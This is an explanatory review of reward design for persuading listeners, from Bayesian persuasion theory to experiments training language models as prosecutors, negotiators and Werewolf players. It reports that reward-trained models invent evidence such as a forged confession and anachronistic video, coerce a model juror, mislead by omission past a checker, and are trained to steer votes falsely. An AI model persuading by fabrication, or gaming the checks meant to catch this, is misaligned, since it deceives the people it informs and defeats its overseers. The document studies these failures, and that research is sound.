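Influence matches the other two columns only because these speakers are extreme cases. Suppose a speaker names the right door 75 per cent of the time. Its words carry 0.19 bits of information, and its belief-accuracy gain is the same. But the listener still does best by always opening the named door, so the influence is a full bit. At 60 per cent accuracy, the information falls to 0.03 bits, but the influence is still one bit. The influence reward therefore gives this speaker a reason to be accurate enough for the listener to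 follow it, but no reason to be more accurate.

Influence can rise as information falls. In the apple example, reporting apples in a third of the cases where the patch was empty raises the speaker's influence from 0.81 bits to 1. The same change lowers the information in its reports from 0.81 bits to 0.31, and its belief-accuracy gain falls too. So a Bayesian listener makes a signalling reward and a belief-accuracy reward agree on average, but the influence reward can still differ from both.

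### Why a correct belief has no predictable drift

The zeros in the last table's shift column are an instance of a general rule. The truthful speaker moves the Bayesian listener from 50 per cent to certainty that the prize is on the left half the time, and to certainty that it is on the right the other half. These movements are large, but they cancel. For any speaker, the listener's average belief in "left" after the message is

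Σₘ p(m) p(left | m) = Σₘ p(left, m) = p(left)

which is the belief it started with. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives this as a standard fact, that beliefs are a martingale, meaning a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. If a listener could foresee that it would be more convinced on average after hearing the speaker, it should be more convinced already.

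*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that a speaker can choose messages to produce any spread of beliefs in a Bayesian listener, as long as those beliefs average to the listener's starting belief. It uses this result to show that the speaker can change what the listener does even though it can't shift the listener's average belief.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. This incriminates 60 per cent of defendants, half of whom are guilty. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting an incriminated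 defendant, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts.

The judge's belief in guilt is 50 per cent after an incriminating result and zero after any other, which averages to 30 per cent, as it must. But the conviction rate has risen from zero to 60 per cent. This increase doesn't depend on how the judge breaks the tie at 50 per cent. Chen and Lin (2023) note in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* that the prosecutor can incriminate slightly fewer innocent people, which gives the judge a definite reason to convict and lowers the conviction rate only slightly.

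Applying the rewards to this case separates them clearly.

| Investigation | Average shift toward guilt | Influence on the verdict | Belief-accuracy gain | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Prosecutor's choice | 0 | 0.97 bits | 0.28 bits | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 0 | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 100% |

The influence reward would be higher for the prosecutor's investigation than for full disclosure, although the judge decides no better with the investigation than with no evidence. A belief-shift reward would have the same expected value for all three options, because it is proportional to the judge's belief. A reward for belief above a threshold, or for the verdict, would be highest for the prosecutor's investigation.

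### What a steady gain from shifting belief implies

Conversely, if a speaker with a belief-shift reward keeps gaining on average, the listener either started with wrong beliefs or is updating them wrongly. This applies to language models trained to persuade, as long as the conclusion assigned to the speaker doesn't depend on the truth. A speaker always assigned the true conclusion can gain steadily from a Bayesian listener, because its reward is then a belief-accuracy reward without the logarithm.

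The two faults leave different traces. Suppose the prize is behind the left door with true frequency p, but the listener starts out giving it probability q and otherwise updates correctly. Let D be the listener's average belief in "left" when the prize is on the left, minus its average belief in "left" when the prize is on the right. Beliefs would average to q if the prize were on the left with frequency q, and correcting for the true frequency gives

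average shift toward "left" = (p − q) × D

D is 0 when the messages carry no information and 1 when they reveal everything. It can't be negative, because a listener that updates correctly never takes evidence for "left" as evidence against it.

If the listener starts out giving "left" a 30 per cent chance and the prize is on the left 50 per cent of the time, a truthful speaker moves the listener toward "left" by 0.20 on average. An honest speaker can therefore earn a belief-shift reward by correcting a listener's mistaken starting belief, but it can't move this listener past the true frequency on average. If the listener starts at 50 per cent and the prize is on the left half the time, any average gain must come from faulty updating, like the credulous listener's +0.40.

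The formula covers a game with two states and a listener that knows the speaker's policy. Alonso and Câmara (2016) treat the wider problem in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. They work out which beliefs a speaker can produce in a rational listener whose starting beliefs differ from the speaker's.

Language models don't seem to update like the Bayesian listener. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. They had a second model score the belief expressed at the start and end of the reasoning, then fitted a line predicting the change in belief from the starting belief. For a Bayesian reasoner, the slope should be zero. A slope of 0.1 would mean that a model starting at 80 per cent moves up by 3 points more, on average, than one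 starting at 50.

Positive slopes were widespread across models, subjects and ways of prompting, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Random errors in scoring the starting belief probably don't explain this, since they would push the slope below zero. Underconfident starting beliefs could produce a positive slope even if the models updated correctly, because good evidence would strengthen those beliefs on average. But those updates should also make the models more accurate, and He and colleagues found that higher slopes went with lower accuracy on questions with known answers.

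The study tested these models reasoning alone or debating a copy of themselves, so it doesn't measure how they respond to a speaker with a goal. Even so, its results make the Bayesian listener a poor assumption for a language model. If a listener grows more confident in its belief whenever it thinks at length, a speaker assigned the side the listener already favours could earn a belief-shift reward just by prolonging the discussion.

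### A listener that learns more slowly than the speaker changes

Most listeners in these experiments learn what the words mean from experience, rather than being permanently credulous or Bayesian from the start. If a speaker changes its code faster than they learn, they can still be interpreting its words by their old meaning.

Suppose the listener counts, for each word, how often the prize turned out to be in each location, and uses those frequencies as its belief. It starts every count at one so that it never rules out a location, and it weights old and new rounds equally. The speaker is truthful for the first half of a long game and swapped for the second half.

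During the first half, the listener learns the code and the belief-accuracy gain approaches 1 bit per round. Then the speaker swaps the two words. When the swapped period has lasted a tenth as long as the truthful one, the listener has found the prize behind the left door after about ten in eleven uses of "left", so it is about 91 per cent sure of the wrong door and the speaker loses about 2.5 bits in that round. The loss shrinks as the counts even out. Over the second half it averages 1 bit per round, and the listener opens the wrong door almost every time.

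The influence reward hardly changes after the swap, because the listener still opens a different door for each word. The information the words carry under the speaker's current code hardly changes either. Training a speaker on either quantity therefore gives it no particular reason to swap or to avoid swapping. The belief-accuracy reward, however, falls from an average gain of 1 bit to an average loss of 1 bit.

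A listener that forgets old rounds recovers sooner. If it used only the last 100 rounds, it would open the right door again about 50 rounds after the swap. A speaker that swapped again around then could still make it open the wrong door much of the time.

Chen and Lin study a speaker with a reason to do this, in essentially the two-door game. The speaker wins whenever the listener opens the wrong door. When the listener hears a word, it opens the door that has hidden the prize more often after that word, and guesses if the counts are tied. If the listener knew the speaker's policy, the speaker could win at most half the time, by revealing nothing.

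Against the counting listener it does better with the following routine:

1. Say "right" in every round until the prize is behind the left door, then say "left".
2. Say "right" in every round until the prize is behind the right door, then say "left".
3. Start again.

In the rounds where the listener hears "left", the prize therefore alternates between the two doors. When the prize is on the left, the counts are tied and the listener guesses. When it is on the right, the left door is ahead by one, so the listener opens the left door and is wrong. The listener is therefore wrong in three-quarters of these rounds, which make up half the game. In the other rounds it is wrong about half the time, so the speaker wins 62.5 per cent of rounds overall.

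The speaker's words always follow a pattern, though. It tells the truth until it says "left", then swaps its words until it says "left" again, and so on. A listener that noticed the pattern would find the prize every time. A signalling loss that accounts for the speaker's history would give this speaker the full bit, even though its actual listener does worse than it would by ignoring the speaker.

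The trick depends on the speaker changing the code over time. Chen and Lin point out that a speaker restricted to one fixed code can't do much better against this kind of learner than against a fully rational listener. Jaques and colleagues' argument that repeated encounters discourage unreliable messages is stronger when the code is fixed, because the listener's past experience is still a reasonable guide to the speaker's behavior.

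A more careful learner could avoid doing worse than if it ignored the speaker. Many standard learning methods have "no regret", meaning that over a long game the learner's average reward comes close to what the best fixed response to each message would have earned. The counting listener lacks this property, since it would have earned more by opening the left door every time.

Even no-regret learning doesn't fully protect the listener. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely states, A and B, and a listener that can bet on either state or play safe. The speaker profits when the listener plays safe in state B. For the first half of the game, the speaker sends one symbol in state A and another in state B, then it swaps them.

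After the swap, the symbol that used to mean A means B. By then the listener has earned only a little from betting on A, so a short run of losses is enough to make it stop. But it has still seen that symbol with A more often than with B, so it doesn't bet on B either and plays safe for most of the second half. The speaker averages about 0.5 per round over the whole game, compared with zero against a listener that knew its policy. The result covers a broad family of learning methods that mostly choose whatever has earned the most so far, including some no-regret methods.

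Lin and Chen also show that a listener is protected if it learns with no swap regret. This means it couldn't have earned much more by consistently replacing one of its actions after a given message with another, such as opening the right door every time it had heard "left" and opened the left one. Against such a listener, the speaker's long-run average reward can exceed what it could earn from a listener that knew its policy only by a margin that shrinks as the game goes on. This holds even if the speaker knows exactly how the listener learns and changes its code at will, provided the listener has no private information.

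That limit removes the advantage of changing codes, but it doesn't make the speaker informative. The prosecutor can still reach a 60 per cent conviction rate under the limit, because the judge in that example already knew how the prosecutor chose the evidence.

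## What do language models learn when rewarded for moving a listener's belief?

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example chooses what to investigate but has to report the result honestly. Wei and colleagues gave language models a similar job without enforcing honesty, and rewarded them for raising a juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. The models became far more persuasive and invented several times as much evidence.

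### Prosecutors and a model juror

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Wei and colleagues took 1,221 of them from the persuasion games in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), and kept 100 for testing. Each game has a short account of the charge and a numbered list of evidence, such as a constable's statement about what he found. Only the prosecutor sees the list, and nobody argues for the defence. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor makes an argument, then the juror replies and writes down the probability that the defendant is guilty.

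The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both small open models, and the juror was a larger Qwen model that stayed fixed during training. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the prosecutor argues the same case several times. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. A strong case raises the score of every attempt, so the model learns only from what made some attempts score higher than others.

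Wei and colleagues used two versions of the juror. The neutral one starts at a 50 per cent probability of guilt, and the stubborn one starts at 10 per cent. They told the stubborn juror to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof and discount vague arguments. They told both jurors to update by Bayes' rule, and that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but any evidence it revealed was true. These instructions lead the juror to expect omissions but accept the evidence it is shown, and it can't catch an invented exhibit because it can't see the list.

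The prosecutor's instructions were to be honest about what it presented, and they described wrongful convictions as a loss for the prosecution. But the reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor was honest or whether the defendant was guilty.

### More persuasion and more fabrication

With the stubborn juror, 100 training steps raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The juror starts with a belief of 0.10, so a shift of 0.86 leaves the juror about 96 per cent sure of guilt. A Bayesian juror could move that far on average only if at least 96 per cent of the defendants were guilty.

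Over the same training, the number of fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six. The 4B model fabricated something in 73 per cent of games after training with the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training with the stubborn one.

In one published transcript, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor, and a constable had found the clothes under a bed in Gutteridge's room. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45 per cent and noted that there was no confession and no eyewitness to the theft. In the second round, the trained 4B model produced a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that began "I took the clothes." It also produced a surveillance video from a public house, with times to the minute, even though the trial took place no later than 1913, before such video existed.

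In another case, the juror was already 92 per cent sure, but the trained 8B model still added a forensic examiner, bank records and a sworn confession, and numbered them as if they were on the evidence list.

The stubborn juror probably leads models to fabricate more because it asks for decisive, specific proof. A model can always make up such proof, even when the real list of evidence contains none.

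Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models, without further training, in two unrelated settings. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with known features. In the other, a nutritionist advises a tired patient, and the truth of each piece of advice is known. Both models fabricated substantially more than before their courtroom training, and the 8B model's fabrications more than doubled. A 14B model trained in the courtroom setting also used more misaligned strategies when it was rewarded for belief shift alone.

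The language model that played the juror also counted the fabrications by comparing each argument with the evidence list, which it could not see as a juror. It counted only specific new facts, such as a named person, an object, a document or a date, and left out unjustified conclusions from real evidence, so the count is more likely to understate the distortion than to exaggerate it. Doctoral students who reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95 per cent of them, though these verdicts covered all the misaligned strategies and not only fabrication.

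Besides training, the position a model is assigned to argue can lead it to say false things. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared model persuaders assigned true and false positions. Those assigned false positions made more false and misleading statements, while those assigned true ones relied more on mathematics and general principles. Wei and colleagues' model prosecutors always argued for conviction, but the results don't separate guilty from innocent defendants, so it's unclear whether the models fabricated more when the defendant was innocent.

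### Which arguments moved the juror

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' arguments into 42 strategies and classed 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, for example by fabricating evidence or misrepresenting a real item on the list. The other seven are coercive. The most common coercive strategy was belief coercion, in which the prosecutor dictates the conclusion, such as by telling the juror that the probability of guilt is now over 90 per cent.

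To find out which strategies were associated with larger shifts in belief, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games with the stubborn juror. Some prompts let the prosecutor argue as it liked, some limited it to one strategy, and some listed which strategies it could and couldn't use. Some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better arguments overall, so a simple correlation between strategy and belief would be misleading. They therefore subtracted the average effect of each case, and of each combination of prompt and model, before calculating the correlations.

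Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication had grown the most in training, and they were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief. Some honest strategies also had positive associations, including logical appeals and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point for later judgments). The same shift in belief earns the same reward whether it comes from good reasoning or an invented confession. Wei and colleagues conclude that training favours whichever effective strategies are easiest to discover.

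These correlations don't prove that any one strategy moved the juror. A prosecutor that fabricates may also write more confidently, for instance. Still, the strategies with the strongest correlations are the ones that became more common under a reward for moving the juror, as one would expect if they worked.

How well they would work on people is less clear. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments about persuasion with what had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotion. A handwritten confession or a forensic report has many signs of credibility, so it may persuade a model juror more easily than a human one. But a person given the stubborn juror's instructions would also look for that kind of proof.

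Training the juror could make it more realistic. The work that supplied the Old Bailey games also trains simulated listeners to follow mathematical models of how people update their beliefs. In one version, a listener might give new evidence, or its own starting belief, from half to one and a half times the weight that Bayes' rule would give it. The training rewards the listener for stating the belief that the model predicts. Wei and colleagues suggest using listeners like these in later studies.

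### Did the models know that the claims were false?

A prosecutor that invents a confession may be lying, or it may have lost track of what is on the list. Wei and colleagues call a false claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the model doesn't.

To tell the two apart, the researchers took 100 fabricated claims from each model at the beginning, middle and end of training, and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true facts about the case. In one version of the test, the model saw the case and the evidence list outside any argument. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer.

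Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, as one might expect when a model cites a video recording in a historical trial. But models with more training more often accepted the same fabricated claims as true. They also made more errors when questioned mid-trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are not deliberate, because the model itself doesn't recognise them as fabrications.

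This conclusion is plausible, but the test can't fully establish it. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would seem to have lost its ability to spot fabrications. A prosecutor questioned in the middle of a trial may also keep lying to the judge.

The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether their false claims are lies either. In a case about an assault on 3 November 1849, a model given a list of forbidden strategies wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then dated a letter to 1 November and said that estate records confirmed it, although neither detail was in the evidence. It also described that date as a week before the assault, when it was only two days before. This could be a lie, but the arithmetic error makes it look at least partly like confusion.

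Wei and colleagues ran a further experiment that gives more evidence about causes. Alongside the belief-shift reward, they trained the models to label claims as true or false. Half the examples were true, either real items from the list or paraphrases of them, and half were false, either earlier fabrications or real items with one detail changed. The researchers included the paraphrased and altered items to stop the models from relying on length or style.

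After this training, the models identified fabrications almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned strategies per game as they had without it. If they had been using these strategies mainly because they couldn't recognise fabrications, the training should have made them use fewer. The models seem to have fabricated because it raised the reward, and GRPO reinforces a successful fabrication whether or not the model recognises it as one.

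### Instructions, clean examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues then tried to keep the prosecutors persuasive without the misconduct. They first defined all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also trained some models, before reinforcement learning, on 614 games in which the checker had found no misaligned strategy. These games came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

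These measures worked at first, but reinforcement learning undid much of their effect, and the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples still behaved better than the others at the same point in training.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the checker found in a game:

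reward = final belief − initial belief + format bonus − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies used)

The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so three misaligned strategies cancel the largest possible gain.

| Approach | When measured | Misaligned strategies per game, 4B | Misaligned strategies per game, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
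| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The penalty limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Under the original reward, the average shift in the juror's belief grew by about 76 per cent for the 4B model and 132 per cent for the 8B model. With guidance and the penalty, it grew by 27 and 26 per cent. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised this growth to 31 and 49 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable if part of the original gain came from inventing evidence, but the better results with GPT-5.4-mini's examples suggest that the models also had trouble finding effective honest arguments on their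 own.

Most of the improvement came from less coercion, and distortion was harder to remove. Coercion may be easier to remove because a sentence such as "I urge you to update your belief" adds nothing to the case, while an invented exhibit adds a lot. The penalty may also contribute to the difference because it counts kinds of strategy rather than individual claims, so a prosecutor that has fabricated one exhibit can fabricate five more without increasing its penalty.

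The same checker applied the penalties and measured the improvement, so the models may have learned to evade it. The doctoral students' review is some evidence against this, because it included games from models trained with the penalty.

A more basic limit is that none of the 11 misaligned strategies covers omission. Wei and colleagues give a second transcript of the Gutteridge case, from a 4B model trained with guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty. The prosecutor cites no note or video and argues from the constable's statements. The juror's belief rises to 35 per cent after the first round and 82 per cent after the second, when it votes to convict. But in those two rounds the prosecutor never mentions Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into her own front room and didn't know how it got into the back one.

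This is paltering, like the car owner's answer about the inspection, and the checker wouldn't count the omission as a misaligned strategy. The list of aligned strategies also includes time pressure and subtle cues that people may not notice. So a low count of misaligned strategies doesn't mean the juror ends up with an accurate belief.

When persuaders are free to lie, they may not usually mislead people without lying. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. Penalizing false statements but not omissions gives them a reason to do this more often.

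### Rewarding every turn of a conversation

The belief-shift reward in the courtroom depends only on where the juror's belief starts and ends, so it doesn't show which of the three arguments changed that belief. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROBE-RPO, a method that rewards the speaker after every turn.

The speaker, another Qwen3-4B model, tries to persuade a simulated person to do something. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer wants a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped create. A larger model, which stays fixed during training, plays the listener and has a hidden profile with its reasons for resisting. The listener can accept, accept on one condition, reject, or end the conversation without deciding.

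After each of the listener's replies, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes/no questions in it:

- Does the speaker understand what worries it?
- Is the speaker persuasive?
- Is it more open to the proposal than before?

The listener doesn't have to write out an explanation. The program reads the probabilities that its network gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and subtracts the second from the first. The average over the three questions is the listener's belief score B, which lies between −1 and 1. The reward for turn t is

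r(t) = [ B(t) − B(t − 1) ] / 2

In one conversation, a laboratory manager tries to persuade a senior scientist to register a study plan in advance and repeat an experiment before publishing. After two turns the three scores are −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96, an average of −0.98. The manager then proposes a specific 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and the scores become 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00, an average of 0.45. The reward for that turn is about 0.72, half the increase in the average. The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, as they do in Hanson's payments to forecasters, so the speaker can't increase its total reward by dragging out the conversation.

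The speaker also receives a final reward of 3 for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on how well the speaker identified the listener's concerns and adapted to them. The turn-by-turn rewards count at half weight. The table gives the results on 120 new scenarios.

| Reward during training | Accepted | Accepted on a condition | No decision | Rejected |
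|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Outcome | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Outcome and judge's score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Belief changes only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| All three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

Adding the belief changes raised full acceptance from 35.8 to 52.5 per cent, mainly by bringing undecided listeners to a decision. The gain is partly due to how GRPO works. If all the attempts at one scenario end with the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Without the belief changes, this happened in 21 per cent of the groups. When the belief changes were included, attempts with the same final reward usually still differed in how far they had moved the listener.

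Giving the belief reward more weight made the speaker worse at getting acceptance. At full weight rather than half, the best version reached only 30 per cent acceptance, although it raised the listener's final belief score just as far. A listener's belief shifts almost as much when it accepts on one condition as when it accepts outright, so the belief reward hardly distinguishes between the two. Liu and colleagues also found that the two rewards favour different behaviour. Explaining who would do what, and by when, worked best for acceptance but worst for the belief reward. Asking about the listener's concerns worked best for the belief reward but had no clear effect on acceptance.

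The trained speaker also did better than the untrained comparison models with two listener models it hadn't trained with. Across 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from 75 per cent of listeners played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 per cent of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5.

The PROBE-RPO reward doesn't depend on whether the speaker's statements are true. The three questions ask how the listener feels about the speaker and the proposal, and the judge scores strategy. Liu and colleagues don't measure truthfulness in their results either. When they analyse how the speaker persuades, they count a message as containing evidence if it offers concrete figures, results or precedents, without checking whether these are real. The scenarios also don't establish whether the doctor ought to accept the new protocol, so there is no true state to compare the listener's belief with.

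Whether this speaker fabricates more after training is therefore an open question. As in the courtroom, the listener wants concrete evidence and can't check it independently. But the speaker can also succeed by asking good questions and offering a workable plan, which a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence can't do.

Liu and colleagues leave ethical constraints to future work and suggest adding a question about whether the listener feels under pressure. This might reduce what Wei and colleagues call coercion, but it would do nothing to stop a speaker who is pleasant and makes up figures.

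### Reading hidden roles and steering votes

Persuading someone of a conclusion is a separate skill from working out whether it is right. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained the two skills separately and then together. In games such as *Werewolf* and *Avalon*, players have secret roles on opposing sides, discuss who is on which side, and vote.

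Rewarding models only for winning worked badly. In *Werewolf*, the average reward for a win rose to about 0.88 at one point but ended around 0.38. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation that Sarkar and colleagues gave for *Among Us*, which is that it is hard to tell from a win or a loss which statements helped.

They then rewarded models for inferring other players' hidden roles from what everyone had said and done, which they call social reading. This reward depends on the truth, but it trains the model's own belief rather than anyone else's. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent in *Avalon* and from 46 to 65 per cent in *Werewolf*, and the other models with finished runs improved too. Zhang and colleagues call the DeepSeek-7B curve for *Avalon* a placeholder because the final run was still in progress. In early versions of that run, the model had become better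 at identifying evil players but worse at identifying good ones.

The influence experiment used *One Night Werewolf*, in which players talk and then vote once on whom to eliminate. The model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf survives. It picked an innocent player and earned a reward when the others voted for that player rather than for the werewolf. Unlike the speaker in the courtroom, whose assigned conclusion might be true, the Minion always argues for a false one, so the model is rewarded directly for misleading the other players.

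The table shows the improvement from the first 20 training steps to the last 20. Zhang and colleagues write these gains as percentages but apparently mean percentage points.

| Model | Votes for the Minion's chosen target | Votes kept away from the werewolf | Wins for the werewolf's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
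| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

All five models improved, but three improved only slightly. Four runs with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised the votes for the chosen target by anywhere from 7 to 26 points.

Influence was easier to learn in *Avalon*, where players vote on whether to approve a team for a mission. The other players voted once without the model's message and once after reading it, so the change in their votes directly measures the message's effect. The influence reward from Jaques and colleagues uses a similar comparison, but here the model earned a higher reward only when the votes moved in an assigned direction. The share of votes that ended with the intended result rose by 10.6 to 21.3 points across the five models.

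A model trained to mislead can also make other agents much less accurate in other group settings. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), such a model joined a debate, planned as it went, and reduced the other agents' accuracy to 25 per cent. Their accuracy was 61 per cent when the model had neither the training nor the planning.

#### Influence without a good reading

Zhang and colleagues also tested both skills without training by changing the prompt. Models played the good side in *Werewolf* and either wrote down their beliefs about the hidden roles, planned what effect to have on the other players, did both, or did neither. The table shows how often they won.

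| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

For Qwen3-4B, planning its influence without working out the roles cut its win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, while doing both raised it to 34 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say the drop occurs because a player who can move the group but suspects the wrong player makes the group's mistakes worse. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Planning influence alone helped the other four models, and if each figure comes from about 100 games, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The more consistent result is that all five models did better with both skills than with either one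 alone.

#### Training both skills together

In the final experiments, one model controlled every player on a side. It was rewarded for reading, influence and useful events during the game, such as voting out an opponent, but not for winning. It was penalized for badly formatted answers and for revealing secret information.

Training raised the good side's win rate from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in six-player *Werewolf*, from 10 to at least 95 per cent in the nine-player version, and from almost zero to between 65 and 75 per cent in *Avalon*. In nine-player *Werewolf*, the trained good side also won between 72 and 96 per cent of its games against nine different models playing the wolves.

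Zhang and colleagues treat the win rate as an outside test because the model didn't train on it. But it isn't fully independent of the training reward, since the model is rewarded for voting out wolves, which is also how the good side wins. One model also plays the whole good side, so many of the listeners who follow the speaker's lead are copies of the speaker. High influence scores may therefore reflect learned coordination within the team as much as an ability to persuade strangers.

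Raters who judged complete games without knowing which model had played gave the trained model an average of 2.52 out of 5 and the untrained one 1.43. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as human, but they also mention an overlap between the evaluator and a Qwen model that played the wolves, so a model apparently did some of the rating. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2025) also train for persuasion in such games, and they argue that earlier work focused on deduction and neglected persuasion.

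A model on the wolves' side earns the influence reward when good players suspect one another, while a model on the good side earns it when others follow its lead towards voting out a player who really is a wolf. The good side's reward therefore depends on the truth, as Sarkar and colleagues' belief-accuracy reward does, though it scores votes rather than beliefs. But it doesn't depend on whether the argument that won those votes was true, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many false claims the good players made.

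## Does rewarding correct beliefs make the messages true?

Sarkar and colleagues trained language models with a belief-accuracy reward, which is positive only when listeners move towards the truth. The models still made up evidence, as speakers given belief-shift rewards did in the courtroom.

### The game and its two training signals

Their version of *Among Us* is text-based and takes place on a small grid of rooms. During training there are four crewmates and one imposter, and only the imposter knows who is who. Crewmates have tasks to complete around the grid and can't see what happens near them while they work on one. The imposter tries to kill them without being seen. A player who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion. Each living player speaks twice, each time in a sentence of at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text), and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates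 win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks, and the imposter wins when only one crewmate is left.

Before the discussion and between messages, the program queries each living crewmate's network about whom it would vote for and reads the probability it gives to each player. These probabilities don't affect the game, but both training signals depend on them.

The first signal, the listening loss, trains a crewmate to identify the imposter. If q is the real imposter and h is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, the loss is

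L = −log p(q | h)

This is the negative log score of the listener's own belief. The listener learns directly from the correct answer, so it doesn't need trial and error.

The second signal is the speaking reward. Let B be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the real imposter. A crewmate that has just spoken earns

r = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

If three living crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to the imposter, and a message changes these to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and the speaker earns a reward of 0.4.

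### How much each signal helped

The crewmates were copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, an open language model. Without training, they won fewer than a fifth of their games, as did a version more than four times larger. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards raised the win rate but didn't teach them to find the imposter. Even a model that had learned to do so beforehand soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability.

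The full method, with both signals, won twice as often as reinforcement learning alone. Most of that gain came with the listening loss, and adding the speaking reward made relatively little difference. Sarkar and colleagues suggest this is because a language model already tends to share its suspicions, so crewmates that form better suspicions also send better messages.

Their comparison doesn't isolate the speaking reward, however, because they also changed the weight on the listening loss. It was 0.1 in the runs without the speaking reward and 3.0 in the runs with it, because the weight strongly affected training stability. The heavier listening loss may therefore account for some of the small gain, or it may have hidden part of the speaking reward's effect.

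The listening loss can also train crewmates to draw better conclusions from what they saw during play. When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on this loss in games where an untrained model wrote the messages, the trained model's accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.62. Those messages were mostly unfocused, so much of the improvement probably came from the crewmates' own observations.

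Later work gives clearer evidence that models can learn to use the information that accumulates in a discussion. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to identify the wolves in *Werewolf* and tested it after each day of talk and voting. The score combined how many wolves it found with how many of its accusations were right. Training raised this score from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third.

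### Invented evidence for a true conclusion

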